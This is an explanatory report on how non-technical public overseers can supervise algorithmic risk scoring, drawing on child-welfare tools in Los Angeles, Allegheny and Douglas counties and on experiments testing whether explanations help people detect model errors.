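# What explanations let non-technical public bodies oversee algorithmic systems

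## Who oversees public algorithms and what they are shown

Public bodies use algorithms to score, rank and flag people, such as families reported for child neglect, welfare claimants whose forms may contain a mistake, and pupils who type something alarming on a school laptop. Some systems follow rules that people wrote, and others follow patterns that software extracted from records of past cases. The duty to supervise them falls mostly on lay overseers, people or bodies with no technical training in how the systems work, such as caseworkers, agency directors, elected councils, school boards, auditors and judges. These overseers get most of what they know about a system from the people who built it or run it.

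Los Angeles County, which has one of the largest child welfare systems in the United States, uses a statistical model to identify high-risk investigations. For *Not magic*, an Associated Press investigation, Ho and Burke asked Brandon Nichols, director of the county's Department of Children and Family Services, how the tool worked. He could not explain it, and said he did not want to call it magic but it was "beyond our expertise and experience". Nichols and officials at two other agencies referred detailed questions to the outside developers. A spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, wrote that the variables and weights in her county's tool were in the developers' code and that the county did not have them.

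The developers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, answered that they publish the data fields and methods of every model a county has fully put into use, and they did so at length for Los Angeles. The director still could not explain his tool, despite this public explanation. Even so, he later praised it, saying in September 2024 that it could become "an extraordinary, real-time tool for social workers", in Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*. As that title suggests, the department was by then citing outcomes for children, which a director can follow without knowing how the model works.

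### How a risk score is made

A risk score is built from past cases. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model based on reports of child abuse or neglect that the county received in 2016 and 2017 and opened for investigation. These reports gave 278,465 records, one per child per report. The researchers built the model on three quarters of the records and tested it on the rest.

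Each past case then needs a label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. For the label, the developers used whether the child entered foster care within 24 months. Community members and other stakeholders preferred this label because lawyers and a court take part in a removal, whereas a single worker has wide discretion to rule an allegation substantiated or not. But placement in foster care is a decision, and a child can suffer harm without being placed, so the developers checked the scores against injuries and deaths. Near-fatal maltreatment, fatal maltreatment and homicide were two to five times as common among the children the model would have flagged.

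The inputs were 292 facts from the department's case records, such as the child's age, who made the report, and earlier allegations and placements. The developers left out race and geography. They had no records from other counties, so a family with a long history elsewhere looks like one with none.

The developers used LASSO regression to turn inputs into a score. This method gives each input a weight, shrinks many of the weights to zero and adds up what remains. They chose it partly because people can read it more easily than the alternatives, but they warn that any single weight "can be misleading". When two inputs rise and fall together, such as prior allegations and prior cases, the method may put most of the weight on one and almost none on the other, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the input with little weight does not matter.

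The last step is to decide how high the model's predicted probability must be for a case to be flagged. Los Angeles flags investigations that score in the top 10%, a share the developers thought supervisors could handle, and that include a child aged ten or younger. Supervisors see the label "enhanced support" and a summary of the family's history, but no numerical score.

Systems of hand-written rules do not use past cases or labels. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from "glass-box" models, which learn from data but remain readable, and "black-box" models, which also learn from data but are not readable. Readable rules can still do harm. The paper gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave. Every line of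 the rule is readable, but the problem appears only when it is applied to real people.

### The overseers and their powers

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which somebody gives an overseer information, explains and justifies it under questioning, and may face consequences. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) adds a condition from Staffan Lindberg, also a political scientist, that the overseer needs measurable expectations to judge against. Public bodies differ in how much power they have to demand information, question those who provide it, and impose consequences.

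The worker who sees each score can override it in an individual case but cannot change the system. It is unclear how often workers defer to the scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they attributed this to the algorithm's reliance on history and failure to account for context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match. This is some evidence against blind deference, but it also means that frequent overrides in such an office are weak evidence that the scores were wrong, since workers might have overridden good scores for the same reasons.

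An agency head can buy a tool, restrict its use or drop it. Oregon's human services department dropped its child welfare algorithm after Associated Press reporting on racial bias in such tools. To make these decisions, the agency has to know which tools it uses. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that state officials found six high-risk systems in use a year after reporting none. *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that auditors examined 26 large agencies in New South Wales and found that many did not consistently register their uses of AI.

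Elected councils and school boards can question the agency, order a report, and refuse funding in the budget vote. In September 2016, the elected Board of Supervisors in Los Angeles asked for a report on the county's existing risk tools and on predictive analytics. It received *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017) the following May, four years before the present model went live.

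Politicians can receive little information about the algorithms they oversee. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city where caseworkers use a hand-coded tool called Avola to judge who qualifies for welfare. Municipal staff told the researchers that the aldermen, the politicians who commission such tools, approve or reject each one based on its risk assessments. The researchers obtained Avola's human rights assessment, which mentions legal tests before launch without describing them. Where the form asked for error measures, the city had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Staff of the city's ombudsman, who mediates residents' complaints and reports to the council, could not have scrutinised the tool from that document either.

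Audit offices have legal authority to inspect the agencies they audit. The Australian National Audit Office produced *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) under a 1997 statute. Auditors can publish their findings and recommend changes, which is how the Queensland Audit Office (2025) describes its job. After one audit report called for ethical risk assessments of AI systems, Queensland Parliament referred it to a committee, which held a public briefing with the auditors in October 2025.

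Auditors can also be lay overseers. Australia's national audit office is still developing the capability for more technical audits of AI, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. But much useful auditing requires no code. The New South Wales state auditor told the agency that collects fines to write down its "key expectations for accuracy and performance", according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*, which is almost word for word the condition Lindberg sets. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for more bias testing of a facial recognition system that checks residents' identity online.

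Courts can order disclosure and stop a system, but only after somebody sues, and people often do not know they have a reason to. Robin Frank, a family lawyer who defends parents in child welfare cases, complained in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* that many people have no idea an algorithm is in use. Trade secrecy is the usual objection to disclosure. In the European Union, a company that raises it must now give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

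### Explanations and outcome monitoring

That judgment concerned an explanation of a single decision, meaning why the system gave one person a particular score, flag or budget. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data was used in the decision and how. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over the algorithm would not. Such an explanation amounts to a what-if test, which changes one input, holds the others fixed and checks whether the output changes.

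An explanation of the system as a whole covers its purpose, inputs, training data, thresholds and known limits. The 2022 Los Angeles document is an example, and it is fuller than what most agencies publish.

Outcome monitoring tracks what happens to the people a system flagged and the people it did not, and compares those outcomes with its predictions. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of this general kind in a July 2026 addendum. Deaths and near-deaths were 23% less frequent after flagged investigations in the pilot offices, where supervisors saw the flag, than after equally high-risk investigations in other offices. The county did not choose the pilot offices at random, and the result measures the flag together with the extra supervision that came with it. Still, if the whole arrangement had been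 useless, the difference would probably have been close to zero.

### Hit rates, false alarms and accuracy

People often misread the results of flagging, though the arithmetic is simple. An invented welfare office has 10,000 claimants, 500 of whom have an error in their claim. The base rate, which is the share of everyone the system checks who has an error, is 5%. The system flags 1,000 people.

| | Error in claim | No error | Total |
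|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged people who do have an error. Here it is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The other 800 flags are false alarms, and the system misses 300 errors. Checking 1,000 people at random would find about 50 errors, so the system finds about four times as many. A council is competent to judge whether that justifies 800 pointless investigations.

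If the vendor instead reports accuracy, the share of all claimants whom the system sorted correctly, the figure is 89% (200 plus 8,700 out of 10,000). A system that flagged nobody would score higher, at 95%. If the software broke and began flagging 1,000 people at random, the hit rate would fall from 20% to 5%, but accuracy would fall only to about 86%, so a council that watched the accuracy figure could easily miss the breakdown.

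Experts also misinterpret these statistics. In testing, the Los Angeles model had an "area under the curve" of 0.830, which means that 83% of the time it gives a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. The 2026 addendum wrongly states that the model "correctly classified outcomes in 83% of test cases". In the test data 13.8% of children entered care, so flagging nobody would have been right about 86% of the time. The 2022 figures imply that the model, at its 10% threshold, is right about 88% of the time. It is more informative that 56.9% of the children it would have flagged entered care, compared with 13.8% of all the children, and that it would have flagged 40.8% of those who entered care.

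### Ways a system can fail

The inputs or the code may be wrong. Staff of the Dutch ombudsman worried that an eligible person could lose their benefits because of out-of-date population records, even if Avola applied every rule as written. People can find such errors by comparing the system's data with the file or the claimant's account. The Los Angeles developers did this before launch by tracing the records behind 42 reports back to their source.

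A system with clean data and correct code can still predict poorly. An explanation of a single decision won't reveal this, because a letter may list exactly the inputs that led to a flag even if the system's flags find no more errors than chance. Someone has to count how many flags find errors and check a sample of the people the system did not flag. Without that sample, the 300 missed errors in the invented office would go unnoticed.

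Errors can fall unequally on different groups. The Los Angeles developers report similar hit rates of 58.0% for Black children, 56.2% for Hispanic children and 53.3% for white children. Their table doesn't list false-alarm rates, but these can be calculated from the other columns. Among children who did not enter foster care, the model would have flagged about 9% of Black children, 4% of Hispanic children and 5% of white children. Both comparisons are correct. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can equalise hit rates, false alarms and missed cases at once, so someone chooses which comparison an overseer sees.

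A model may be built to predict the wrong outcome. It can predict foster placements very well and still be a bad guide to danger at home, and monitoring can hide this. Busuioc describes a feedback loop in policing, where a prediction sends more officers to an area, they make more arrests there, and the arrests confirm the prediction. Flagging a family could likewise bring closer supervision, which could lead to some of the removals the model predicted. Outcomes that the agency does not decide, such as injuries and deaths, are a better check.

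Finally, staff may misuse a system that works properly. They may follow its output despite contrary evidence, a tendency known as automation bias, or use its scores for a purpose its builders never tested.

To catch a failure, overseers have to see evidence that would have looked different if the system had been working properly, and recognise it. This test applies to every case, whether it concerns Allegheny County's child welfare score, the care budget formulas of Arkansas and Idaho, the welfare fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam, public algorithm registers, student monitoring software or the laws on human oversight. The Dutch aldermen who read about Avola's errors had no such evidence. Nobody had counted the errors, so the sentence they read could have described a very good or a very bad tool.

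In Los Angeles, caseworkers and their managers have sometimes caught the mistakes of a child-welfare risk model. Since July 2025, three offices have also used the model to flag low-scoring reports that they might close without a full investigation. Staff in all three told interviewers that it sometimes flagged neglect reports where the hotline's notes described something that plainly needed investigating. Typically the family had little history on file, and the model had treated the lack of history as low risk. Staff noticed because the procedure made them read the notes next to the flag. The developers then planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, in which managers would record their reasons whenever they rejected a flag and the team would check whether anyone reported the same children again.

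## Allegheny County: hotline workers and miscalculated risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, created an accidental test of whether staff notice a risk model's mistakes, on a much larger scale than in the three Los Angeles offices. From August 2016, the county's child welfare hotline workers kept using a risk score that the fault had distorted, without detecting the fault.

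### The score on the screen

Allegheny County received 15,768 reports about children in 2017, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse. For the other reports, 11,751 that year, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator (screening the report in) or close the report (screening it out), and a supervisor decides. The screener spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report.

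The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before that decision. At the click of a button, the software collects more than 100 facts about each child from a county data warehouse that links 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health care and jail bookings. Two models use these facts. One estimates the chance that the child will be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigates. The other estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. Both use logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts, as the Los Angeles model does, and converts the sum into a probability.

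Each probability then becomes a score from 1 to 20 according to its rank, so that each score covers a twentieth of the children. Every child on the call gets two scores, so a family with three children produces six. The screener sees only the highest score, next to a drawing of a thermometer. The screen doesn't show which child or model that score came from, the reasons for it, or the facts behind it.

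If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software also displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a supervisor can still close the report. In the tool's first full year, staff screened in 63% of the flagged reports and about 30% of the reports with the lowest scores. Investigators never see the score.

### Wrong zeros

The tool looked up each family's data while the screener was working on the report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault that made these live database queries wrongly return zeros. The affected data included past contact with child welfare, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. Wrong zeros would mostly lower scores, but they could also raise them. The county reported that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, so losing that information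 would presumably raise their scores.

The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, recalculated each score from the correct records and compared it with the score the screener had seen. They left out reports that the county was legally required to investigate, reports on families with an open investigation, and reports without a score, which left 27,575 child records from 11,802 reports. Some scores differed only because the file had changed since the call, for instance when investigators identified a different adult as the perpetrator. The researchers thought such changes were unlikely to affect a score much.

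*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer paper with the same main title, reports how often the displayed score was wrong. Of 10,946 hotline reports between August 2016 and December 2017, 53% were shown with a score that was too low, 24% with one that was too high and 22% with the correct one. Most errors were small, and only about one case in ten was off by more than five points.

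The screeners paid attention to the tool. They screened in around 45% of all reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Of the reports that qualified for the mandatory flag under the recalculated scores, they screened in 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, hotline workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the score blindly, they would have screened in equal shares of all reports with the same displayed score, whether or not it was correct. Investigators, who couldn't see the scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families with an underestimated score and for only 15% of the others in that range. The hotline workers had apparently picked out families with real problems that the score had understated.

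Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm. The Allegheny screeners avoided many errors of omission but dealt less well with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference in screen-in rates between reports with overestimated scores and those with correct scores, except at the top of the scale. There, staff screened in 66% of all reports that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed one by mistake.

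De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for the good results. The screeners could still open the county's records, which showed the family's true history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were studying past events, and they left open whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

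That doubt matters more as the tools spread. StateScoop reports that the federal Administration for Children and Families recently held a roundtable to encourage more child welfare agencies to adopt such models. In agencies that have used them for years, a growing share of staff will never have worked without a score.

### Whether the screeners noticed

The data fit equally well with screeners detecting the errors and with screeners ignoring the score. Suppose a screener never looks at the score and decides from the phone call and the family's file. The correct score summarises much of the same file, so among reports that display a 13, those that should have displayed a 19 have the more worrying files. She would therefore screen in more of them, producing the gap between 60% and 30% without knowing that any score was wrong.

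Records from before the launch support this. Screeners had no scores then, but when the researchers calculated what the scores would have been, they found that reports with higher scores were already more likely to be screened in. Screeners did not ignore the tool altogether, since their decisions changed after it arrived. But most of the apparent correction could come from screeners working as they had before.

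De-Arteaga and colleagues judged a score mistaken if it differed from the one the model was supposed to give, but the model can be wrong about a family even when its inputs are right. Investigators' decisions to open a case are a better check on the model because they did not depend on the score, although they exist only for reports that were screened in.

Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other facts in the file which scores the fault would distort, so the errors were not random. Among investigated families with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low were more likely to need services, with about 2.8 times the odds of having a case opened or reopened. The fault therefore seems to have understated risk most often for the families at highest risk, making the screeners' independent reading of the file more important than it would have been with random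 errors.

The reanalysis also weakens the finding on wrongly displayed flags, because there were only 41 such reports. If the 2020 group was about as small, the true figure behind the 57% could be between roughly 42% and 72%, a range that includes the 66% for all flagged reports. When Fogliato and colleagues compared the 41 with similar reports that had no flag, staff had screened in more of the wrongly flagged ones, and investigators then found less reason to act on them. This points towards automation bias, though the evidence is weak with so few cases. Requiring staff to ask permission before disregarding a flag would also be expected to produce this pattern.

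### Two years without an alarm

Screening in the right families protected them but did not reveal that the software was broken. The county confirmed to the Associated Press, in an April 2022 story that the Pulitzer Center also published, that for more than two years the tool had sometimes displayed scores that were too high or too low, and that it had since fixed the problem. Counting from the launch, the fault lasted past August 2018. It may have ended when the county introduced the tool's second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019).

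It is unclear how the county found the fault. The researchers wrote only that the county found it some time after launch, and they praised the county for being open about it. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault afterwards.

The county had several safeguards. Just before launch, its researchers scored the same historical cases in the data warehouse and in their own software to check that the warehouse ran the model correctly. Because this check used old records, it could miss a fault that arose only when the tool queried live databases. After launch, the managers of the child welfare office reviewed a quality report every month. If they kept to that schedule, they read about two dozen reports while the fault persisted.

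Screeners had seen odd scores as well. In surveys that the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates ran for the county, nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said this happened frequently. They told a supervisor, looked at the data themselves or contacted the technology staff. Some of these reports may have led to corrections. For its first four months, the tool displayed a score of 0 for newborns, which the county fixed at the end of November 2016. That month the county also corrected two faults involving missing or duplicate client identity numbers, and this may well have been the same repair.

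The wrong zeros were harder to spot. A newborn's score of 0 is clearly an error because the scale starts at 1, but workers can't tell from a score of 12 alone that it should have been 17.

In its 2018 document, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also promised a function that would let workers report scores that seemed wrong or surprising, with the developers reviewing every report. The county expected it by July 2018, nearly two years after the tool's launch, but the August update still described it as planned. Until the function arrived, there was no single place to collect individual screeners' doubts.

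Overrides of mandatory flags did leave a record, and the county wrote that it documented and reviewed them. Neither the researchers nor the county, in its statement to the Associated Press, credited those reviews with finding the fault. The figures published in 2022 show why they probably could not have found it:

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
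| Should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |
| Total | 932 | 10,014 | 10,946 |

Of the 932 flags that appeared, 891 (about 96%) were correct, so a manager who checked the flagged reports for mistakes would have found hardly any. But the tool failed to flag 1,958 of the 2,849 reports it should have flagged, more than two thirds, and staff could close those without the extra hurdle that a flag imposes.

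According to the two papers' combined figures, staff screened in about 66% of the flagged reports. Without the 41 wrong flags, they would have screened in between 66% and 67%. The override rate would have barely changed, so it could not have revealed this fault.

People nevertheless drew conflicting conclusions from the override rate. In February 2018 Eubanks (2018), who had just published *Automating Inequality*, a book critical of automated welfare systems, took the fact that staff had overridden the tool in 30% of top-risk cases as a sign that the tool had "an unacceptably high rate of error". The county cited a similar figure to show that its staff were free to disagree with the tool. Eubanks also quoted a magazine report that screeners and supervisors would get less discretion to override it. That change would make sense only if the staff were the ones making mistakes. None of these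 interpretations concerned the broken queries, and the override rate could not confirm any of them without a check of how the overridden cases turned out.

Counting the flags would have been more useful. Each score on the placement model is designed to cover a twentieth of children, so about 15% should score 18 or more. One such child is enough to flag a whole report, so more than 15% of reports should be flagged. In the researchers' data, 26% should have been flagged, but only 8.5% were. Comparing that rate with the design is only a rough check, because the researchers had excluded many reports and the families reported to the county may have changed since the developers built the model. Still, a rate so far below the design is a reason to ask questions, and a director with no technical training could have asked them if someone had written down in advance how many flags to expect.

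The comparison that the researchers eventually made is even better. Every month, someone could have recalculated the scores for a sample of recent reports from the records and checked them against the scores displayed on the screen. Programmers would have to do the recalculating, but anyone can read the resulting list of paired numbers and check that they match.

### What caseworkers do with a surprising score

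Transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, help to explain why individual workers' doubts seldom lead to an alarm being raised. Wildeman, Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick and Katharine Sadowski had recordings of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county was running a randomised trial, so only some teams had access to a risk score. The score resembles Allegheny's, runs from 1 to 20, and predicts placement outside the home within 24 months. Those teams discussed each report before looking up its score.

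The transcripts show how the workers came to ignore mid-range scores and explain away the ones they disagreed with. After one team struggled with a difficult report, the tool returned an 8, which did not help them. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also displayed the percentage of children at each score who had been placed outside the home. This could have helped the workers interpret mid-range scores, but nobody in the transcripts discussed it.

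Workers accepted scores that agreed with the team's decision, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning one. When a score surprised them, they looked for an explanation, such as that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it had no data on the latest events at home. Many of these explanations were sound, since the tool could not take the current report into account. But some were guesses about a system that the workers had not been taught in any detail. For example, they expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the Douglas tool did not use those records.

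These two habits make people very unlikely to notice a faulty score. No one comments on a wrong score that agrees with the team, and the team explains one that disagrees in a way that would also fit a working tool. Allegheny screeners who doubted the tool told the county's evaluators that it could not take individual circumstances into account, such as a family that was improving with help. This was a real limit of the model, but screeners could have used it in the same way to explain any odd score that the zeros produced.

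Hearing more about the tool did not necessarily help. In the Allegheny survey, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicted and how to use it, and 89% said they understood the data behind it. But in interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners said they had received little information about how the tool worked. They found it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they had made a collective game of working it out. The Douglas teams guessed scores too. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and stuck with 8.

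That game comes close to being a test of the tool. Workers guessed before anyone saw the score, so a written record of guesses and scores would show if the gap between them suddenly widened. One Douglas caseworker said that if the score was not high after a child's death in the family, there was "a problem [with the tool]". A supervisor could check that prediction against past cases in an afternoon. But the teams used their guesses to pass the time or lighten the mood, and nobody collected them.

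The Douglas study is limited to one county in the first months of a new tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, it gives strong evidence that scores rarely changed decisions in those meetings. The researchers identified only two reports in which a high score led a team to reverse its decision, and they found no significant association between scores and decisions across all the reports.

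### What the field trials add

Workers elsewhere have been more willing to act on a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors of investigations received a risk score with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Fewer of the children were reported again, and the researchers found no sign that the score widened racial disparities.

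The trial in Douglas County had more modest results. According to Wildeman and co-authors, teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports and treated low-risk ones much as before. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and estimated that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by only around 1%.

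Both trials are consistent with staff reacting mainly to scores at the top of the scale. That is sensible when the tool works, but when it doesn't, it concentrates the harm in those scores. A wrong score in the middle may change nothing, while a wrong score at the top can lead to an investigation. When a high score is missing, staff lose a prompt they would have acted on. Allegheny's fault was largely of this last kind, so it did the most harm where the tool could have helped most.

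The trials compare having a score with having none, so they can't show how well staff cope with a broken one. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to give hotline workers wrong scores on purpose. An accident like Allegheny's is therefore valuable evidence, even though it is untidy.

### Would an explanation on the screen have helped?

De-Arteaga and colleagues also considered what would have happened if the tool had shown its reasons or the facts it used, but reached no firm view. Screeners might have noticed the wrong facts and discovered the fault. They might equally have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original records, and overlooked more of the families whose scores were too low.

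Much depends on what the explanation contains. Suppose the screen had listed the values used to calculate the score, including "previous reports: 0" for a family whose thick file the screener had just been reading. The contradiction would have pointed to an error in the data rather than in the model. A screener who saw this five times in a week could have reported a specific problem to the technology staff.

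A more common kind of explanation lists the few facts that raised a score most. It would probably have hidden the fault, because in a model that multiplies each fact by a weight, a fact recorded as zero adds nothing to the score, so the missing reports would not have been listed. The screener would have seen a short, believable list identical to the one for a family with little history.

Some evidence supports the worry that summaries discourage people from reading further. More than 60% of the screeners in the Allegheny survey said that they rarely or never made an additional search when the score was high. Some had already finished searching, which is harmless, but others saw no need because the score used the same data. Skipping the search would be reasonable if the tool had read the data correctly. It had not, and trusting the score made this fault dangerous, because only the screener's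 own reading of the file could keep a wrong zero from leading to a closed report.

The design has since changed, though not in this respect. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes a later version that shows numbers for scores in the middle of the range and replaces many of the highest and lowest with the labels "High Risk Protocol" and "Low Risk Protocol". The Douglas caseworkers found middling numbers the least useful. A screener who sees "Low Risk Protocol" cannot tell a family that scored 2 from one that scored 10, and is even less likely to notice that the score is a few points too low.

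## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice errors

The Allegheny screeners saw no reasons for a score, so we can't tell from their records whether reasons would have helped them notice the wrong zeros. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by deliberately giving volunteers wrong output, which puts no child at risk. They show several groups the same output, add an explanation for some groups, and count how often each group rejects the wrong answers.

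Other studies measure only whether people like or trust a system more, and their results can be very different. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of software that made recommendations about nurses' shift plans. Participants welcomed its explanations, and some said the explanations would make them more willing to act on its advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted it. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking.

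### Two common kinds of explanation

A contribution list shows how much each input moved one person's score. Suppose a welfare office scores claims for the risk of a mistake and flags any claim with 50 points or more. The model starts each claim at 10 points and adds 8 for each missed appointment, 6 for each change of address in the past three years, and 2 for each year on benefits. The average claimant has missed one appointment, moved once and received benefits for three years, and scores 30. One claimant has missed three appointments, moved twice and received benefits for four years, and scores 54.

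The list compares her with the average. She missed two more appointments than average, which adds 16 points at 8 points each. Her extra move adds 6 and her extra year on benefits adds 2. The total of 24 is the gap between the average score of 30 and her score of 54. Her screen would show "missed appointments +16, changes of address +6, years on benefits +2".

More complicated models need another step, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model adds 12 points only for people who have both missed an appointment and moved. For somebody who has done neither, adding the missed appointment first changes nothing, and then adding the move raises the score by 12. In the opposite order, the missed appointment seems to add all 12 points. SHAP, a widely used method based on cooperative game theory, averages over the possible orders and credits each input with 6. This can still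 mislead, because removing either input would take away all 12 points.

To produce a "what would have to change" statement, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, the software alters the claimant's inputs, recalculates the score each time, and looks for a small change that brings it below 50. With two missed appointments instead of three, she would have scored 46, so she could be told that this change would have avoided the flag. One fewer move would also have avoided it, with a score of 48. Whoever designs the letter decides which of these true statements she reads.

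Three invented faults in this office show how far either explanation would help a lay reader:

| Fault | Contribution list | "What would have to change" statement |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three missed appointments belong to another claimant with the same name | The claimant would spot the mistake, but a caseworker would see an ordinary number | The same, provided the statement mentions appointments and not moves |
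| The office trained the model on claims that inspectors had chosen to check, not on claims with mistakes | A reasonable-looking list of inputs | A reasonable-looking change |
| Migrants move house more often, so the system raises more false alarms about them | "Changes of address +6", with nothing about migrants | One fewer move, with nothing about migrants |

A what-if test on nationality would not expose the third fault either. Nationality is not an input to this model, so changing it leaves the score at 54. Address changes act as a proxy for nationality, and only a count of false alarms in each group would reveal the pattern. Someone could find the second fault by asking what outcome the model learned to predict, which belongs in an explanation of the system rather than of one decision.

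A list of only the facts that raised a score would probably have hidden the incorrect zeros in Allegheny's data, but a full SHAP list can show a zero as a negative contribution.

### Early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight inputs.

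The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screens. Participants shown the two-input formula were also the best at guessing what the model would predict, but this understanding did not help them catch its mistake.

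Two further experiments in the series fit the researchers' suspicion that the detail of the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the difference between seeing and not seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The Douglas County caseworkers did something similar to the first experiment when, for fun, they guessed a score before looking it up.

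Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, found a similar difference between understanding a system and judging its output. They tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed, the software that chooses which posts a user sees. All the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them decide whether it was biased, but were less useful for judging whether its output was correct.

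Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for the reviews), so that each had a chance to correct the other. Each condition had about 100 people. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that counted most.

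People working with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or people alone, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, participants got 89% right when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned early on to be suspicious of the AI.

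### Explanations in fluent prose

For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments as explanations or condensed them from a textbook, including a plausible case for each wrong option. Language models now produce such arguments automatically. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered factual questions with help from a language model. The model's explanations made them rely more on its answers, both right and wrong.

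Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. A source gives readers something outside the system to compare with the answer, and anyone who reads closely can notice a contradiction, so neither check needs technical skill. But the model doesn't always contradict itself when it is wrong, so a consistent explanation does not show that the answer is correct.

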